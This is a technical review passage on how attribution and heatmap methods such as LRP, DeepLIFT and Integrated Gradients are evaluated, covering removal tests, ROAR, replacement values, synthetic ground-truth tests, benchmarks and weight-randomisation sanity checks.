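Removal tests for heatmaps grew out of research on LRP. Bach and colleagues used handwritten digits in which every pixel was close to −1 or 1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They flipped pixels in 1,011 images of a 3 and 983 images of a 4, and recorded the average prediction.

Flipping pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring, sharply lowered the prediction for the correct digit, while flipping pixels with scores near zero hardly changed it. The high-scoring pixels included empty ones beside the digit, and flipping these turned a 3 into an 8. Bach and colleagues had decided against comparing heatmaps with an outline of the digit because that would have counted the empty pixels as errors.

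Bach and colleagues also computed LRP scores for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted against it. Some of the 3s became 8s at intermediate stages, but the 4s turned into a noisy blob on top of a stick rather than a clear 9. The experiment compared LRP scores only with one another, so it couldn't show whether another method would have done better. Bach and colleagues acknowledged that digits slightly favoured their approach. They also foresaw the problem with photographs, where a grey box may hide a flower but won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

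Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs and to other methods. They removed square regions of 9 by 9 pixels, filling them with random values, and summarised the curve by the average drop in the score:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] · Σ [f(x) − f(x after k removals)], for k = 0, …, L.

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, so a higher value is better. In the linear example, gradient times input has an AOPC of (0 + 6 + 9 + 10)/4 = 6.25, and the gradient has an AOPC of 4.25.

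On three large image collections, LRP did better than gradient saliency and Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method, using the settings from the original LRP paper without tuning. But the gradient maps contained only magnitudes, so evidence against the class could rank near the top, and removing such evidence raises the score. The result is therefore good evidence that LRP ranks regions better than gradient magnitudes do. The experiment wasn't published in a journal until 2017, but it predates DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients and doesn't compare LRP with either.

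### Inputs the model never saw

A photograph with hundreds of grey squares looks like nothing in the training data. If the output collapses, the network may have lost important information, or it may simply be responding badly to an unfamiliar picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour:

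| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed, same network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed, network retrained on such images | 63.53% |

Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so nearly all of the collapse came from the unfamiliar inputs.

Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than it does when pixels are removed at random. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets at removal levels from 10% to 90%, with five training runs each, for a total of about 1,350 networks.

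The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP or DeepLIFT, and they caution against extending the results to methods they left out.

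### What retraining measures

Retraining on inputs with features removed avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. But the test then measures the accuracy of a new network, which may use different features from the one the heatmaps explain.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrates this. Of 16 features, four carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a source of noise. They tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

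Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. Yet a least-squares model like theirs will generally give the 12 features some weight, because they help it subtract the shared noise from the other four. Removing them therefore makes the original model's predictions worse. The plain test correctly showed that the model used these features, and ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them. An engineer choosing which measurements to collect needs ROAR's result, while a refused borrower needs to know which features the original model used.

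Redundant features cause a related problem. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a heatmap traces a bird accurately, removing the top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise birds from that shape, so a good heatmap would get a poor score.

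ROAR also seems to favour blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When pixels were removed according to the rankings from DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. It also slightly outperformed the paper's own method, InputIBA, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps.

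Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this suspicion into a general objection. Blurring a finished heatmap requires no access to the model or the data, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it can't add information about the model. Yet such processing often improved ROAR scores. Across three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to score better in both ROAR and a variant called ROAD. One likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. A higher ROAR score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the maps being compared are about equally smooth.

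### The replacement value can reverse a ranking

Without retraining, the choice of replacement value matters even more. In the linear example, suppose x1 is typically 5 and the other two features are typically 0. An analyst who uses these typical values as replacements gets different curves:

| Replacement values | Area, gradient times input | Area, gradient | Area, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3.33 | 6 | 5 |
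| (5, 0, 0) | 7.5 | 6.83 | 7.5 |

The gradient now performs best, and gradient times input does no better than chance. Removing x1 lowers the output by only 1, because its value of 6 is close to its typical value of 5. The shares measured the difference from zero, but this test measures the difference from typical values. To test a method on what it measures, the replacement value has to match the method's reference input, but matching them also gives that method an advantage over others.

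In *Back to the Baseline* (2024), Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied this problem on an ImageNet classifier, computing deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 explanations with 11 replacement schemes. The schemes included noise, single values such as the mean, shuffled or locally averaged pixels, and images that kept only part of their frequency spectrum. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly from one scheme to another, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

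They also give a proof for linear models. If removed features are replaced with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score, since they all rank features by weight times value. If removal instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1, they state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best. This second result has a sign error, because adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The gradient's order is best if the noise is subtracted and worst if it is added. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is used, but also on the feature values when zeros are used.

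Insertion gave much more stable rankings on the classifier, but that stability was a poor reason to trust it. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it mainly rewards a heatmap for quickly bringing the image closer to the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which earlier work had proposed as a remedy, didn't produce stable rankings either.

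None of the schemes both removed information well and kept the images familiar. Filling the gap with a generative model can restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a realistic fill replaces the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimise an image until the values entering the network's last layer are zero, and use its pixels as replacements. This gave a better compromise than the existing schemes. But it requires a separate image for each network, and a better compromise doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

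### How many words are left

Tests on language models have another hidden variable, the amount of text kept. Some recent tests remove words at random rather than in a fixed order. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which is between 0 and 1, and set the vectors of the removed words to zero. "Soft sufficiency" measures how much of the model's original next-word distribution remains. "Soft comprehensiveness" measures how much the distribution changes when high-scoring words are more likely to be removed instead.

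Under this procedure, a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan show the consequences in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). For film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the original test gave these results:

| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
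|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

Random scores beat DeepLIFT because they kept four times as many words.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed target. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With α = 1/2, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average, and the ranking stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

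They applied the corrected test to two language models and five datasets. On soft sufficiency, every method now beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, against 0.887 and 0.517 for DeepLIFT. The larger lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, whose scores were several times higher than those on the other datasets. Without that dataset, both methods average 0.55.

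Random scores are still hard to beat after the correction. For one of the models, they averaged 0.499 on soft comprehensiveness, slightly above the gradient's 0.490. The methods beat random scores only when the target was above half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods misorder the top words. The correction also removes only one of the two problems, since zeroed word vectors are still unfamiliar inputs.

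### Why criteria with the same name conflict

Shanklin and colleagues show that these criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, although all of them are presented as measures of faithfulness. In their example, a model with four features returns 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The rationale is the two features with the highest scores.

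| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one criterion. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1. The example proves that such conflicts can occur, but it doesn't show that they are common.

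The small networks suggest that disagreements between sufficiency and comprehensiveness are hard to avoid when features interact. In the saturated network at (1, 1), where either input is enough, a rationale that names only i1 is perfectly sufficient but has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible. In the minimum network, the same rationale has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

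Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the criteria disagree because they test different claims, not because some of them measure the same thing badly. A highlighted sentence can reasonably be read as claiming that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough for the prediction. The evaluator therefore has to decide which claim the explanation makes to its users.

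Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

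Correcting only the record of credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason listed on the notice. If that record is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The notice divides the score as intended, but it fails a test based on what the applicant could usefully correct. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in general, because it assigns zero to both factors when either alone would trigger the same penalty.

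### What a removal test has to state

A removal score is hard to interpret unless the study reports the following details.

- **Replacement value.** State what took the place of the removed features and how it relates to each method's reference input. Repeating the test with a second, quite different replacement shows whether the ranking of methods survives.
- **Order and amount.** State whether the ranking used signed scores or magnitudes, how large each removed patch was, and whether every method removed or kept the same amount.
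- **Output.** State whether the curve shows a logit, a probability or accuracy, and for which class. For a retrained network, also make clear that the result concerns what a new model can learn.
- **Random control.** Average over several random orders, using patches of the same size and smoothness as those in the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues added an edge detector as a second control, since it produces plausible-looking maps without any knowledge of the model.
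- **Criteria.** Use at least one test of whether the prediction depends on the highlighted features and one of whether they are enough to support it. If the two disagree, report both and say which claim the explanation's users will rely on.

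## Comparing methods where the right answer is known or shared tests exist

In a removal test, researchers remove features and infer from the change in output which ones the model relied on, so the result depends on the removal method. They can avoid some of this uncertainty by constructing a case where they already know at least part of the correct attribution.

The simplest way to get a known answer is to plant a signal in the data, as Shrikumar and colleagues did when they inserted two motifs into simulated DNA. A good attribution should then highlight the motifs if the network learned to use them. But the network in *AttributionLab* reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the planted features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes between knowing how the data arose and knowing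 what the trained model does. Only the second makes it possible to test whether an attribution is faithful.

There are two ways to get an answer of the second kind. One is to include examples with missing parts in the model's training data, so that removing a part later produces an input like those it was trained on. The other is to build the network so that some inputs can't affect the output.

### Disconnecting part of an image

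Rao, Böhle and Schiele rewired image classifiers in this way for a test called DiFull ("fully disconnected"), described in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022).

1. Take ImageNet photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence and arrange four of them in a two-by-two grid.
2. Run each photograph through the convolutional layers separately.
3. Give each photograph its own copy of the final classification layers, so that its logit depends on that photograph alone.
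4. Explain the logit of one photograph and compute the share of all positive attribution that falls inside it.

A perfect score is 1, and a heatmap that spreads its attribution evenly over the grid gets 0.25. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so a method that highlights anything typical of that class will mark both, even though the bottom-right photograph has no connection to the top-left logit. The test needs no replacement value because it cuts the connections without changing the pixels.

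For comparison, Rao and colleagues ran an older test, the grid pointing game, in which the network processes the whole grid and the four photographs show different classes. The right answer is less certain in this test. In one grid, a dog in the bottom right raised the logit for a different breed in the top left. A heatmap that highlighted both dogs would be faithful to the network but lose points.

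The first version of the study included neither LRP nor DeepLIFT. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, added LRP and extended the tests to seven networks. They computed 2,000 attributions per method in each setting.

On DiFull, LRP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were all nearly perfect. The gradient-based methods were bound to do well because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion did well for a similar reason. Grad-CAM failed because it averages gradients over all positions, so it can't separate the two photographs of the same class. RISE did poorly because a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it shares a random mask with pixels that matter.

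DiFull is therefore good at catching gross errors. Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because the test can't check how a method divides credit within the connected photograph. A heatmap that put all the credit on one random pixel of that photograph would get a perfect score. In the minimum network, where both inputs are connected, the attributions (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) would all pass.

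The grid pointing game separated the methods more clearly. When applied to the input pixels, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input placed positive attribution outside the target photograph almost as often as inside it, while LRP localised well. Grad-CAM also did well, but it explains only the last layers of the network, which is an easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the last convolutional layer too, they localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over these two methods comes from the layer where people normally apply it.

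Blurring the attribution maps also improved localisation. On VGG-19, Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels and blurred with a very wide filter localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also improved gradient times input on VGG-19, but brought no systematic improvement once the network had batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that normalisation centres the activations around zero, which scrambles the signs of the contributions.

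### Why LRP localised well

The best-performing LRP setting used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and zB at the input. Rao and colleagues replaced z-plus with LRP-γ and varied γ from 0 to 0.25 to find out why this setting did best. Attributions were poorly localised when γ was 0.01 or less, especially at the input pixels, but higher values gave good localisation at every depth tested.

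Rao and colleagues explain this by noting that the score counts only positive attribution, and that a rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves the signs the relevance had near the output. If the heatmap at the last layer is positive in the correct photograph and negative elsewhere, the pixels will have the same pattern. The good score at the pixels may therefore be weak evidence of how the lower layers work. The z-plus rule is also the one that gives (2, 0) in the minimum network, with no credit for the input that limits the output.

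They add a more serious warning. Because z-plus depends on how a network is built, pixels without any influence on the output can receive high relevance. A small network shows how this happens:

y = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x2).

The last two terms cancel, so x2 has no effect. At (1, 3) the output is 1. The z-plus rule ignores the negative term and divides the output between the first two terms in proportion to their values, 1 and 3, so x1 gets a score of 0.25 and x2 gets 0.75. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both give the correct scores, (1, 0), because they keep the negative term, which cancels the positive x2 term.

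LRP passed DiFull because the disconnected photographs in those networks had no path to the logit. The result doesn't cover inputs that are connected to the logit by paths whose effects cancel.

### Silhouettes and small tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derived their known answers by removing parts from the artificial bird images in FunnyBirds, which are assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training images include birds with parts missing. Each part's reference score is the drop in the model's output when that part is removed, and every pixel of the part gets that score.

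They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, dropped three classes that had differed only in colour, and trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining 47. For tabular data, they trained a small network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each feature's reference score is the change in the network's output when that feature's value falls by one step.

Three measures compare the attributions with the reference. Similarity takes the smaller of the two scores for each feature and adds these up. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution of scores is from the other. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the attributions separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 being chance.

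| Task and measure | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes, similarity (high is good) | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| Silhouettes, AUC (high is good) | 0.555 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Silhouettes, divergence (low is good) | 1.895 | 1.905 | 1.903 | 1.217 | 1.551 |
| Tabular, similarity (high is good) | 0.636 | 0.642 | 0.980 | 0.560 | 0.601 |
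| Tabular, divergence (low is good) | 2.011 | 1.983 | 0.092 | 3.806 | 2.315 |

On the silhouettes, DeepLIFT ties for first on similarity, but LIME scores clearly better on the other two measures. DeepLIFT's lead on similarity also means little because the scores vary so much between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 for DeepLIFT. LIME and KernelSHAP use a segmentation step that separates the bird from the background before they assign any scores. This raises their AUC even if they can't distinguish parts of the bird, such as the wing and the tail.

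The plain gradient won on tabular data because the test measures how the output responds to a very small change, which is also what a gradient measures. In the investor's formula, lowering each investment by one unit would reduce the output by its coefficient, 1.05 or 10, and a test based on those coefficients would mark the correct shares of 1,050 and 100 as badly wrong. The tabular result therefore gives no reason to think that DeepLIFT divided the difference from its reference incorrectly.

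The reference for the silhouettes has a similar limitation. It is computed by removing one part at a time, which is a form of occlusion, so if either of two parts is enough for the prediction, both get zero. Training on incomplete birds makes the altered images resemble the training data but doesn't solve this problem.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also converted each silhouette into a time series of the distance from the bird's centre to its outline. RISE came closest to the reference on this task. They didn't test DeepLIFT or LRP on it, and they didn't test LRP on the other two tasks either. They caution that synthetic tests complement evaluations on real applications but can't replace them. A table with three features, for example, is far simpler than a hospital's records.

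### When the model has learned only part of the answer

A test with a planted answer measures the model and the attribution method together. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) show how to separate the two in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They simulated cells with 128 genes and specified which genes regulate which others. They then trained a transformer to predict how intervening on one gene changes the activity of all the genes.

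LRP attributed each predicted activity to the model's inputs, including the input that encodes the intervention. If the model has learned the network and LRP is faithful, that input should be most relevant for the genes that the targeted gene regulates directly. The researchers ranked the genes by this relevance and compared the ranking with two others that need no attribution method, one based on the changes the model predicted and one based on the changes in the simulated data.

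LRP recovered the direct targets about as well as the model's own predictions did, but much less well than the simulated data did. Most of this shortfall arose because the model had learned only part of the information about the targets in the data. Someone who compared the LRP scores only with the true network could easily have attributed the shortfall to LRP.

The choice of control mattered just as much. In a second version of the test, the researchers assumed that an analyst knows the regulatory links only for the six genes that respond most strongly to each intervention. LRP then did clearly better than choosing targets at random. But its scores matched the true network no better than they matched rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The scores identified genes that respond strongly, but not which of them were direct targets.

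The study also used real cells. Models predicted each cell's type from the activity of its genes, and LRP ranked the genes for each prediction. The researchers used average precision to measure how near the top the known marker genes appeared. This is the average of the precision at each marker's position, so two markers in first and third place give (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. In two families of models, ranking genes by relevance gave far higher average precision than ranking them by activity. For blood-cell subtypes, average precision was higher when the prediction was correct.

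Marker genes describe a cell's biology, however, and a model can use other genes to identify the cell. A faithful attribution would then score badly against the markers. Cell2Sentence models also take genes as input in order of activity, so a gene may get high relevance because it is informative or because it comes early.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that their LRP scores for the simulated cells were faithful to the model and robust to the choice of rules. For the gene network, they also tried occlusion, either removing the intervention from the input or masking the targeted gene. The main comparisons with markers and the gene network don't include DeepLIFT, so they can't show that LRP is a better choice than DeepLIFT for cell data. The first author has published with Montavon and Müller, two of LRP's inventors.

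### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Most studies compare a few methods on a few metrics. For *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues built a much larger benchmark called LATEC. It covers photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each. They ran each of 17 methods wherever it applied and scored the results with 20 metrics, giving 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes and three measure the complexity of the heatmap.

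The table gives the average ranks of six methods, where 1 is best. It uses ranks instead of raw scores because the metrics have different units. The study compared 17 methods on photographs and scans and 14 on point clouds. Expected Gradients is another name for GradientSHAP, the averaged form of Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Photographs: faithfulness | Photographs: robustness | Scans: faithfulness | Scans: robustness | Point clouds: faithfulness | Point clouds: robustness |
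|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that Expected Gradients is consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, and recommend it as a first choice. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it. Their table supports the recommendation for photographs and scans, but on point clouds Expected Gradients ranks only about eighth of 14 methods on both criteria. On photographs, DeepSHAP has a better average rank for faithfulness than Expected Gradients.

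In the benchmark, metrics with the same purpose often disagree. On photographs, DeepLIFT ranks second on deletion and fourteenth on ROAD, although both metrics remove features in order of attribution. LRP ranks first on sufficiency and eleventh or lower on each of the other ten faithfulness metrics. A researcher who used a single metric could therefore have ranked either method high or low, depending on the metric.

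To measure the disagreement, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less across the metrics than random ranks would. For faithfulness on photographs, Expected Gradients met this test for every combination of dataset and architecture, but DeepLIFT and LRP met it for only 22%. DeepLIFT's average rank of 7.5 therefore hides more disagreement among the metrics than a similar average would for Expected Gradients.

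Different metrics can also produce different rankings of methods on tabular data. In 100 repeated experiments on each of two datasets, DeepLIFT came first on predictive power, LIME on infidelity and Integrated Gradients on sensitivity to small changes in the input.

Averaging over many metrics doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of them may repeat one another. In the LATEC results for scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods identically, so the average counts that ranking three times. Counting it once would move DeepLIFT ahead of Expected Gradients, improving DeepLIFT's average rank from 7.2 to 5.9 and Expected Gradients' from 7.0 to 6.1.

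Klein and colleagues attribute LRP's low ranks to the way it concentrates relevance on very few pixels, which can leave out important ones. This concentration also puts LRP first on complexity for photographs. All three complexity metrics treat pixels independently, so they rate scattered single pixels as simple and the smooth region of a Grad-CAM map as complex. The researchers found this counter-intuitive and advise caution.

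The LRP result also depends on the rules used. On transformers, Klein and colleagues used a version of the z-plus rule because LRP did not conserve relevance there. They did not test AttnLRP, so their advice to use another relevance method for transformers applies to the older rules. For DeepLIFT, both Klein and colleagues and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built on Captum, which offers only the Rescale rule, so neither benchmark provides evidence about RevealCancel.

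Finally, Klein and colleagues point out that they compared methods with one another and didn't examine whether any single method is faithful, so the method ranked first of 17 could still be poor.

### When the testers propose a method

*Playing the Network Backward* derives a new variant of the αβ rule from its two-player game and compares it with older methods. The variant concentrates relevance on the strongest routes through the network. The main experiment used a vision transformer and 565 test images in which people had outlined the objects.

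The researchers were careful to tune every method that had settings, including the older ones, on a separate set of images, and they tried 2,021 configurations in all. For the main results, they chose the settings with which each method best located the objects.

| Method | Localisation (high is good) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (low is good) | Largest change under small input changes (low is good) |
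|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| New variant | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The new variant located the objects best, while AttnLRP did best on pixel flipping and the standard αβ rule was the most stable. When the researchers chose the new variant's settings for faithfulness instead, its pixel-flipping score improved to 6.78, which is still worse than AttnLRP's. According to the paper, sharper routing can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the object.

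Localisation depends on this sharpness. When the setting that controls it was changed to make the routes more diffuse, the heatmap spread into the surroundings and the localisation score fell from 0.723 to 0.461. If the network relies partly on those surroundings, the more diffuse map could be more faithful despite its lower score.

The new variant still localised best on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, even though only the older methods were retuned for that dataset. It scored 0.685 on VGG-16, compared with 0.613 for LRP-ε, and was narrowly ahead on ResNet-50, with 0.719 compared with 0.711 for LRP-γ. The LRP rules again did better on pixel flipping.

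The form of a heatmap can affect a method's score on the pointing game, another localisation measure, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. KernelSHAP scored highest, at 0.961, but it gives all the pixels in a region the same score, so it got a hit if any pixel in its top region lay on the object. When the researchers instead drew a single pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

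### Who won which test

Only Klein and colleagues compared LRP and DeepLIFT directly. DeepLIFT had better average ranks for faithfulness on all three kinds of data, while LRP was more robust on point clouds. The other tests compare one of the two with different competitors, so users can't choose between LRP and DeepLIFT based on those results.

| Test | Measure | Best method | LRP and DeepLIFT | Did the same paper propose the winner? |
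|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, disconnected photographs | attribution inside the connected photograph | several backpropagation-based methods, nearly perfect | LRP among them; no DeepLIFT | no |
| Rao and colleagues, connected grid | attribution inside the target photograph | LRP with z-plus | no DeepLIFT | no |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, silhouettes | similarity to the reference | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | no LRP | no |
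| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, silhouettes | AUC and divergence | LIME | DeepLIFT well behind; no LRP | no |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tabular data | similarity and divergence | gradient | DeepLIFT fourth of six; no LRP | no |
| Klein and colleagues, photographs | average faithfulness rank | DeepSHAP | DeepLIFT tied for fourth, LRP fifteenth of 17 | no |
| Klein and colleagues, photographs | average robustness rank | Expected Gradients | DeepLIFT eleventh, LRP fourteenth of 17 | no |
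| *Playing the Network Backward*, vision transformer | attribution inside the object's outline | new variant of LRP-αβ | LRP-γ and AttnLRP best of the older methods | yes |
| *Playing the Network Backward*, vision transformer | pixel flipping | AttnLRP | LRP-γ second among the methods shown | no |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, real cells | marker genes near the top | LRP | compared only with gene activity and chance | no |

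## Checking reliability

In Rao and colleagues' connected grid, the LRP setting with the best localisation used the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers. With this rule in every layer, the heatmap can stay almost the same when the network's last layers get random weights. A localisation score doesn't reveal this fault. To find such faults, reliability checks compare heatmaps before and after a change to the weights, the input encoding or a few pixel values.

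### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the best-known check:

1. Compute heatmaps for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmaps again for the same images.
3. Continue downward, layer by layer, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the original ones at each stage.

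A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change considerably when that learning is removed. The measures of similarity between heatmaps were rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, a correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG), and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. For one X-ray of a child's bones, Guided Backpropagation gave almost identical maps for a trained network and a fully randomised one. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later reported a bug in the code that had made the Guided Backpropagation maps look too stable in the early layers. Their own maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

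For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. A small example shows how this can happen. If the input is (10, 1, 0) and the gradient changes from (1, −1, 2) to (−2, 1, 1), the products change from (10, −1, 0) to (−20, 1, 0). The signs are reversed but the order of the absolute values is the same, so a heatmap that shows only magnitudes would look almost unchanged.

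Adebayo and colleagues expected DeepLIFT and LRP-ε to behave similarly, since both approximate gradient times input on ReLU networks, but tested them only on handwritten digits. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP maps change when the model's weights are randomized. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), DeepLIFT's similarity scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.72 across three measures. SplitLRP, the paper's own variant of LRP, scored about 0.99 on HOG and 1.00 on rank correlation, so its maps barely changed.

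In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no general relationship between digits and labels.

### Why some LRP rules ignore the last layers

The z-plus rule passes only positive shares of relevance down the network. Sixt and colleagues show that this makes the heatmap depend less and less on the layers near the output.

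Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second sends them 40% and 60%, respectively. The table shows two explanations, one that starts with all the relevance on the first neuron and one that starts with all of it on the second, as might happen for two different classes.

| Layers passed | Start at the first neuron | Start at the second neuron |
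|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 5 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

Each layer mixes the relevance and shrinks the difference between the two explanations to 30% of its previous size. After five layers, the rounded scores no longer show where the relevance started.

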